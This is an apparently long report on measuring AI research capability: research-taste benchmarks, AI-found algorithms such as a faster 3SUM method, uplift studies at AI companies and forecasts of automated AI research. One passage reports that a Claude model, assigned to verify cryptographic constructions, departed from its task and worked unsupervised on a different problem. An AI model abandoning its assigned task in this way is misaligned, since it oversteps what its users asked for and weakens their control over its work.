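| TASTE | Preferences of confident experts | A scoring guide | 60% | 77% |
| Wen and colleagues | Results in published papers | 6,000 solved examples, earlier papers | 64.4% | 48.9% |
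| TasteVal | Scores from new experiments | Results of its own experiments | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 1 by definition |
| TastyBench | Speed of citations | Descriptions of the methods | No useful prediction | Not tested |

Models may predict published results better than expert opinions partly because of the training data available. The model that did well on published results had trained on thousands of similar examples, and it did poorly without them. Nobody has trained a model on thousands of expert preferences about safety proposals and then tested it on *TASTE*. Results are easy to collect from old papers, whereas each expert preference takes up a researcher's time.

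The human scores aren't comparable either. Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which a researcher had a strong opinion, while Wen and colleagues chose a challenging set. Experts may have scored 77% on the first and 48.9% on the second just because the first had easier choices.

*TasteVal* differs more fundamentally, because a model can try a poor idea, see the score and change course. Models have also improved at predicting such scores. Given a project's earlier experiments and their results, the best models predict the next score with an error about halfway between that of a crude guess and the minimum that random variation allows. Good feedback makes up for a lot of bad guesses, and companies also need it to train models by reinforcement learning.

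This leaves open whether taste learned where results are easy to check carries over to questions where they aren't. The reply to readers of *TASTE* calls this uncertain, and suggests that models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-check task readily improved the others. The METR results fit that view, as do the results in *TASTE*. Opus 5 matched the experts on *TasteVal* but did only about as well as guessing on *TASTE*, although the two tests cover different subjects, which may also explain the gap.

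### Does picking good ideas mean being able to produce them?

A model that can recognise good ideas could in principle produce them by writing a great many and keeping the best. How well this works depends on how reliable the model's choices are. Imagine a knockout tournament of 64 ideas, in which a judge picks the better of two in each match. The best idea has to win six matches. If the judge is right 64.4% of the time, it survives with probability

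$$0.644^6 \approx 0.07$$

A judge who guesses would pick the best idea 1.6% of the time, while one with 77% accuracy would pick it 21% of the time, so even a modest ability to choose is useful. This calculation treats all comparisons as equally hard, but a judge should find it easier to tell an excellent idea from a terrible one than from another good one.

But the tournament can only find the best idea entered. If none of the 64 ideas contains the step that a problem needs, even a perfect judge will choose one that doesn't solve it. Tests in which models choose between finished proposals don't measure whether a model can come up with that step, because the proposals are given to it.

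Where models have had to supply the ideas, the results are less impressive. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions on *TasteVal* by how they related to published work. It classified many as combining known components and some as changing one, but none as containing a component that was missing from the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs found no such component either. However, the human submissions also contained none, and only 8% of them changed the structure of a known component, so a 40-hour project with a clear target may not reward invention by people or models.

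*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers in broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. But an excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would also score badly in this comparison. A year-long simulation of AI research by the institute Ai2 doesn't depend on matching particular papers. Its simulated papers were less varied and less novel than real ones, and the weakness was in generating the papers rather than in choosing collaborators or earlier work to build on.

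Other fields show a similar split. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

A more direct test would have models and people propose ideas on the same problem, hide who wrote each one, and carry all of them out. This would take a lot of work. The 35 unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used, about half from an AI system and half from researchers, took an average of 103 hours each to carry out, or about 3,600 hours in total. Those were all new ways of prompting a model, which are among the easiest ideas in AI research to try.

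## What does AI's record outside benchmarks show?

Carrying out every proposed idea to find the best one takes thousands of hours, but two other kinds of evidence don't require answers known in advance. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Researchers also tried to measure how much faster AI companies improve their models now that AI does part of the work.

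### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

Some of the clearest solutions come from theoretical computer science, the branch of mathematics closest to programming. Its researchers study how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of the problem. One standard problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do among −7, 1, 2, 5 and 9. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For n points, the textbook method takes about n³ steps.

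Decades of work had sped up these methods, but never by enough to lower the exponents 2 and 3. Many researchers came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems must be hard too. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the assumption for both problems with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths.

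The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and the new method adds overhead. The result is important because many specialists had thought it impossible to lower the exponents at all.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about multiplying two tables of numbers. One table has N rows and D columns, the other has D rows and N columns, and D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but the question requires only about N²/√D of them, at scattered positions. These are the approximate costs, leaving out constant factors:

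| Method | Steps | With D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate each wanted entry separately | N²√D | 10N² |
| Calculate the whole product with Coppersmith's 1982 method | Slightly more than N² | Slightly more than N² |
| New algorithm | N²/D^0.063 | 0.75N² |

The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries. The theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸ with these exponents, so for D = 100 the tables would need at least 10³⁶ rows, which is too many for anyone ever to run it.

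### What did Claude contribute?

An Anthropic employee was using an internal research version of Claude to investigate open problems in cryptography. One of them concerned constructions that are secure only if a related problem, Zero-k-Clique, is hard. Claude's task was to verify and improve the constructions, but it instead developed a faster algorithm for Zero-k-Clique, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It generated 16 million tokens in the session, without human input.

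In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who work on problems of this kind at Columbia and MIT. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's arguments with other researchers' published links between problems, and derived further consequences, including a version of the algorithm that prepares the tables in advance and then answers questions about single entries. After they finished the paper, Anthropic had an internal model verify the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

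Recall can't explain this, because there was no finished answer to recall. A published solution would have overturned an assumption that a whole research field relied on, so it is hard to imagine that one had gone unnoticed.

The result is a new derivation because one step appeared in no available source, though most of its parts were old. A sceptic could still call it interpolation, since Coppersmith's method and the algebraic identity by Schönhage on which it depends were both more than forty years old, and the links to 3SUM and shortest paths were also in print. The new step was the observation that Schönhage's identity has properties that make it possible to skip unneeded operations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried to skip operations in this way, using a better-known identity and others, but they lacked that observation and failed.

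### Two more algorithms in November

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. No algorithm could do much better, because any algorithm has to read the network first. The problem had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three verified, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

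A day later, OpenAI released an AI solution to a problem in linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with its labour and materials. The established efficient methods can need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and limits. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes finding such an algorithm as one of the field's two big open problems.

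As with 3SUM, specialists had long looked for these algorithms and would have recognised a published one. Together the three results show that language models can do more than recombine known methods in known ways. They don't show how often a model succeeds on open problems, or whether it could do the same in a field without proofs.

### Why proofs are a favourable case

A proof is either valid or not, and checking it requires no experiment. A model can therefore try many approaches in one session, discard those that fail and present the one that works. Apte's weight-decay rule could not be checked this way, and the size of its benefit was still in dispute after long training runs. If an AI system proposed a hundred such rules, someone would have to run an expensive experiment to test each one.

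People had also done much of the work of choosing the problems. Spanning trees and linear programming had been famous open problems for decades, so the models didn't have to work out that solving them would be valuable. The 3SUM result is a partial exception, because the employee chose the subject but Claude departed from the task and found something more important. That looks like the research taste that benchmarks have trouble measuring, but it is only one session, and a model that often abandons its assigned task would usually be a nuisance.

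Published successes also don't show how often AI fails. A company that solves five out of five problems can publish the same five papers as one that solves five out of 5,000. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted mathematics, lists dozens of claims about open problems, including a 1979 conjecture that models from three companies helped disprove. It treats the list as evidence of the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems AI has solved.

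### Five new solutions from 700 problems

*From Solvers to Research*, a Google DeepMind study from early 2026, provides the missing figure for how many problems an AI system attempted, though for easier problems and older models. The system worked through 700 conjectures listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed during his career. Human experts evaluated what it found and classified 13 of the conjectures as addressed. For five of these, the system had found seemingly new solutions on its own, while the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

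Five new solutions out of 700 problems is a rate of about 0.7%. Using 13 out of 700 as the success rate would be misleading, because it counts old solutions along with new ones. *From Solvers to Research* also points out that nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open. This makes little difference to the rate of new solutions, because even if half of the problems had forgotten solutions, the rate would be five out of 350, or about 1.4%.

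It makes more difference to what a single success means. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in the database roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources, some obscure, and an answer may appear in a paper that never mentions him. At the end of October 2025 the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, and some of those probably had published solutions that nobody had connected to them.

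GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems around January 2026, and a system called Aristotle translated proofs into Lean. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, problem 397, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model could have learned the solution from a collection of contest problems. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is correct. Problem 728 really was open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

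Most of the apparent discoveries in the Google DeepMind study were old, while the 3SUM result was almost certainly new. Few mathematicians had spent long on a typical Erdős problem, so it was quite likely to have an overlooked solution or an easy one, whereas specialists had worked on 3SUM for decades. One solution to a problem with that history is better evidence that AI can derive new results than several solutions to neglected problems.

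The 0.7% is also badly out of date, since the study came before the models that produced the October and November results. But even a system with a low success rate can be useful. Five right answers to 700 open questions would help a company that could easily tell which five were right, though in this study identifying them took human experts.

### How can anyone measure uplift?

The other kind of evidence concerns AI research itself. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, and the simplest way to estimate it is to ask them. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers typically estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the effect. METR (2026) also criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic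 had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Even honest and accurate survey answers depend on the question. In its own survey, METR (2026) distinguished uplift in speed from uplift in value. If a researcher who used to make two graphs a day by hand now makes twenty with an agent, graph-making is ten times as fast. But if the first two graphs contained nearly everything the researcher needed, the day's work is hardly more valuable.

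METR ran randomised trials, which avoid relying on opinion, in which software developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. By February 2026, METR (2026) had found that this design no longer worked well, because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were increasingly missing from the data. These may well be the developers AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some developers also chose different tasks when they could use agents, so the tasks in the trial no longer represented their normal work.

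Researchers can also count what people produce. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what such a figure implies for a researcher who divides the day between coding and other work. In the model he used, described by METR (2026), the uplift U is

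$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become per hour, and σ measures how easily extra code can take the place of other work. Suppose coding took half of the researcher's time and is now eight times as fast. The uplift then depends heavily on σ:

| How code and other work combine | σ | Uplift |
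|---|---|---|
| Every project needs them in fixed proportions | 0 | 1.8 |
| Extra code can replace some other work | 1 (in the limit) | 2.8 |
| Extra code can replace other work easily | 2 | 4.5 |

The first row assumes the researcher still has to do all the thinking, which now takes up most of the day. The last row assumes the researcher can replace some of that thinking by programming more experiments. METR doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth for AI research, so it tested a range of values. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone plausibly more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done.

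Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily double the company's rate of progress, because their experiments would still have to share the same processors. Measuring the effect on progress requires examining the models the company produces.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

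METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

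The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

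METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thinks that other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the 80% could mean that AI contributed about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and that progress would otherwise be about 1.2 times as fast. The estimate is the judgement of people who had seen much more of the evidence than outsiders can, but no experiment supports it, since nobody can run Anthropic for a year without AI and compare.

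Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down. METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of this material.

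In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, but "about 2" would have been much more informative.

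### Benchmarks inside the assessment

The 1.9 figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, so it isn't independent of benchmarks. The index can have the same problems as those benchmarks, such as leaked answers, bad tests and training aimed too narrowly at the kind of task being tested.

These faults don't necessarily produce an acceleration. METR compared two rates of growth, so if recall had added five points to every model's score throughout the period, the rates would be unchanged. To produce an acceleration, a fault would have to have grown since October 2025, which could have happened if, for example, Anthropic had begun to train much more on tasks that resemble the tests. Saturation could make growth look slower, because a model close to the maximum score has little room to show improvement, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

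OpenAI has published data on how well its models predict the next piece of text before they are trained to follow instructions, a measurement that involves no coding tasks or hidden tests. According to METR, the prediction error in this data has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. This makes it less likely that the recent acceleration is only a product of particular benchmarks, at least at OpenAI. But larger training runs also lower the error, so the faster fall doesn't by itself show that AI assistance was the cause.

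### The same task with two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids having to persuade people to work without AI. Every participant had the same task of making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

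The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends this kind of comparison because nobody has to give up AI and researchers can easily write new tasks. Random assignment also prevents enthusiasts from choosing the better model. The disadvantage is that the 1.8 measures the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the gain over working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5 times as fast on this task as people without AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 2.7 times as fast as people without AI, but we can't tell from the pilot whether 1.5 is the right figure.

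As on *TasteVal*, reaching the same result sooner doesn't necessarily lead to a much better final result. The pilot used one task, whose objective can be measured by timing, and METR presents it as a test of the method. Almost every benchmark tests the model alone, so the pilot is mainly useful so far because it measures people and AI working together, which is how most AI research happens.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

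Anthropic may not be typical. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

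However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements could both be true. The October report concerned a measured rate of progress, while someone speaking in an interview may use "major factor" loosely. AI could also contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress, if the remaining improvements were getting harder to find. And a company can release models more often by making each one a smaller improvement. But the October report is the better evidence, because it describes a measurement that could have shown an acceleration and didn't.

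The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely heavily on AI for programming, yet one reported a steady rate of progress and the other seems to have roughly doubled its rate. Differences between their indices of progress may explain part of this, and so may differences in how well their researchers use the tools.

### Which stages of research does this evidence cover?

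The open problems and METR's pilot exercise different parts of a research project:

| Stage of research | Open problems in algorithms | METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Mostly chosen by people | Supplied |
| Forming an idea | Yes, by the model | Yes, by a person and a model together |
| Designing an experiment | Not needed for a proof | Yes, to see which changes save time |
| Writing the code | Hardly at all | Yes |
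| Running it on scarce compute | No | A little |
| Interpreting the result | Only whether the proof is valid | Mostly read from the running time |
| Deciding what comes next | Within one problem | Within an eight-hour task |

The open problems show that a model can supply an idea that specialists had missed, which SWE-bench is least able to show. They provide almost no evidence about whether it can run experiments carefully. A model that found the 3SUM algorithm might still run Apte's comparison without tuning both sides, because the proof did not require that kind of care.

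METR's assessment of Anthropic covers every stage at once, because a bad choice of question or a misread experiment would also slow the company's progress. But it can't show how much AI helped with each stage. The index would rise at the same rate whether AI had made the engineering several times faster while people still chose all the questions, or had helped moderately with everything. The published assessment has no separate figures for the different stages of training a model.

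METR's other findings suggest that AI's help is uneven. It judged that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR had also evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026).

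That is roughly what one would expect if models were improving fastest where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check the answer in both 3SUM and the speedrun, although only one of them required an idea that nobody had published. People still do other parts of AI research, including choosing which large training run is worth its cost. A company may get only a few such attempts a year, and it can't use a proof checker to find out beforehand that it has chosen badly.

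## What do forecasts of automated AI research take from these tests?

To predict when AI will automate AI research, a forecaster can choose a measure, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what value would correspond to automation. METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used measures. During 2026, several forecasters began to rely more on uplift and research taste, partly because nobody knows how long the time horizon would have to be for automation.

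### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity on each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, this gives two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. Agents then attempt each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

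METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon because the exponent is zero when t equals h. An imaginary agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 should succeed on about 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is about an hour and a half.

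The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

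METR tries to exclude work that splits easily into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, some of the whole-program rebuilds that would take a person weeks or months might count as much shorter tasks.

### Longer tasks and a faster trend

On METR's original set of 170 tasks, the time horizon of the best models doubled steadily, about every seven months, between 2019 and 2025. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of those tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so the strongest models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. Time Horizon 1.1, released early in 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

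The new tasks also changed the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR tested mostly the same models on both sets of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It prefers the new set, but the choice of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

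The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. With so few hard tasks, the results for the best models became very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

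Kinniment and colleagues addressed this in November with a further set of tasks, Time Horizon 2. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. The group reported that the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months.

METR cautions that the people it times know little about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's. The older tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an AI researcher who has spent years on the same code does in a day.

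The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

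This affects the trend since 2023. In Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 has a time horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, reaches an hour, so the models between them crossed the range where doublings come more easily. A forecast that includes those years may overestimate how easily later doublings will come. Fithian found a nearly even scale outside this range, so more recent growth is a better guide to future growth.

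### How long a horizon would an Automated Coder need?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used time horizons to predict a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its original model, the group used the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute the milestone would need. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the computing an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of processors.

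The predicted date depended heavily on judgements about how fast time horizons double and how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, who now estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

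A simplified calculation shows the effect of each change separately. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the slower rate. Lowering the target to one year saves nearly 9 months. The faster rate saves another 16, because a small change in the rate adds up over many doublings. The actual model gives earlier dates because it lets later doublings come faster than earlier ones.

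How much faster the later doublings come is another judgement, because nobody can measure it yet. An agent that reliably notices and corrects its own mistakes might keep working on a task of almost any length, so going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks could be easier than going from one hour to two. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, changing the model's setting for this effect could move its date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

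### Why the forecasters turned to uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the most weight to coding uplift instead in their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were unsure what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It is easier to guess how much faster a company's programming would be if AI could do all of it.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

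$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 5 \times 4.25 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives an idea of how firm the date is:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
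| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |

The forecasters considered the evidence or models behind all of these alternatives. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average uplift of 4. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic users had avoided taking part. The full AI Futures Model implies a median uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder. Using 32 as the target adds only about four months to the forecast, so uncertainty about the target matters much less here than it did with time horizons.

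It is harder to estimate how fast uplift is growing. In Anthropic's surveys, it went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model, Mythos Preview, was better than the longer trend predicted. They also suspected that employees overestimate their uplift. If employees always report three times the real gain, the doubling time is still right, but if they overestimate it more over time, the doubling time is too short. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

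The forecasters kept time horizons as a second method and added a third based on the leading AI company's revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He chose the target and growth rate for each method himself, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if different people had chosen them. He made these choices before seeing the results, but the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced them.

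### A model without time horizons

Kwa had already built a forecast that leaves out time horizons. The model in his February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. In the model, people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do three-quarters of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human attention.

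The speed at which software improves then depends on human labour L, computing power C and the efficiency already achieved, S:

$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing contribute. This β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and is unrelated to the logistic curve above. As software and computing improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 but never reaches it.

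Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. His median date for more than 99% automation was in 2032. Several of his assumptions push the date later, such as ruling out complete automation and not treating better research taste as a separate source of speed. The parameters were educated guesses, and he wrote the model up in about 15 hours. Its results depend most on β and on how much more capable AI must become to automate further tasks. Benchmarks measure capability but not the fraction of tasks automated, so a forecaster still has to guess what fraction a given level of capability would automate.

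### Probabilities from demonstrations

By April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He raised it mainly because the latest models had exceeded his expectations and agents had completed very large software projects that were easy to check. He doesn't derive his forecast from a formula.

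His exact figures depend on what counts as automation. He gave 30% to a milestone he calls parity, when a company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave 26% to full automation, when losing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031, well after 2028, because he thought many things could delay it.

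Greenblatt, for example, used a coding result in his forecast without treating it as a measure of research. He wrote that models' judgement was improving more slowly than their general skill at working as agents. The software projects still changed his forecast, because they suggested training was more effective than he had thought and because faster engineering could speed up development of the next models. He also warned that his probabilities were unstable and that he had changed them noticeably within a week.

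### The forecasts after METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in early November affected forecasts more than any new benchmark score did. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

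Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They therefore tried several other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
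| Extending employees' own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the AI Futures Model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The forecast dates are close together, but the methods share some evidence. Several start from the pace METR reported, and two use Anthropic employees' estimates of their own uplift. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, it would make progress about 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as before. The low end would have been much less surprising. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May, its forecast dates became later.

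Benchmarks remain important in these forecasts because the main evidence METR could publish for the acceleration was an index of benchmark scores. The research-taste method also depends on tests of judgement. In August, the group had already raised its estimates of how fast taste improves after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, which developed *TasteVal*. If hiding the score on *TasteVal* does make models less efficient, a forecast that extends the trend in taste may describe research with quick feedback better than research as a whole.

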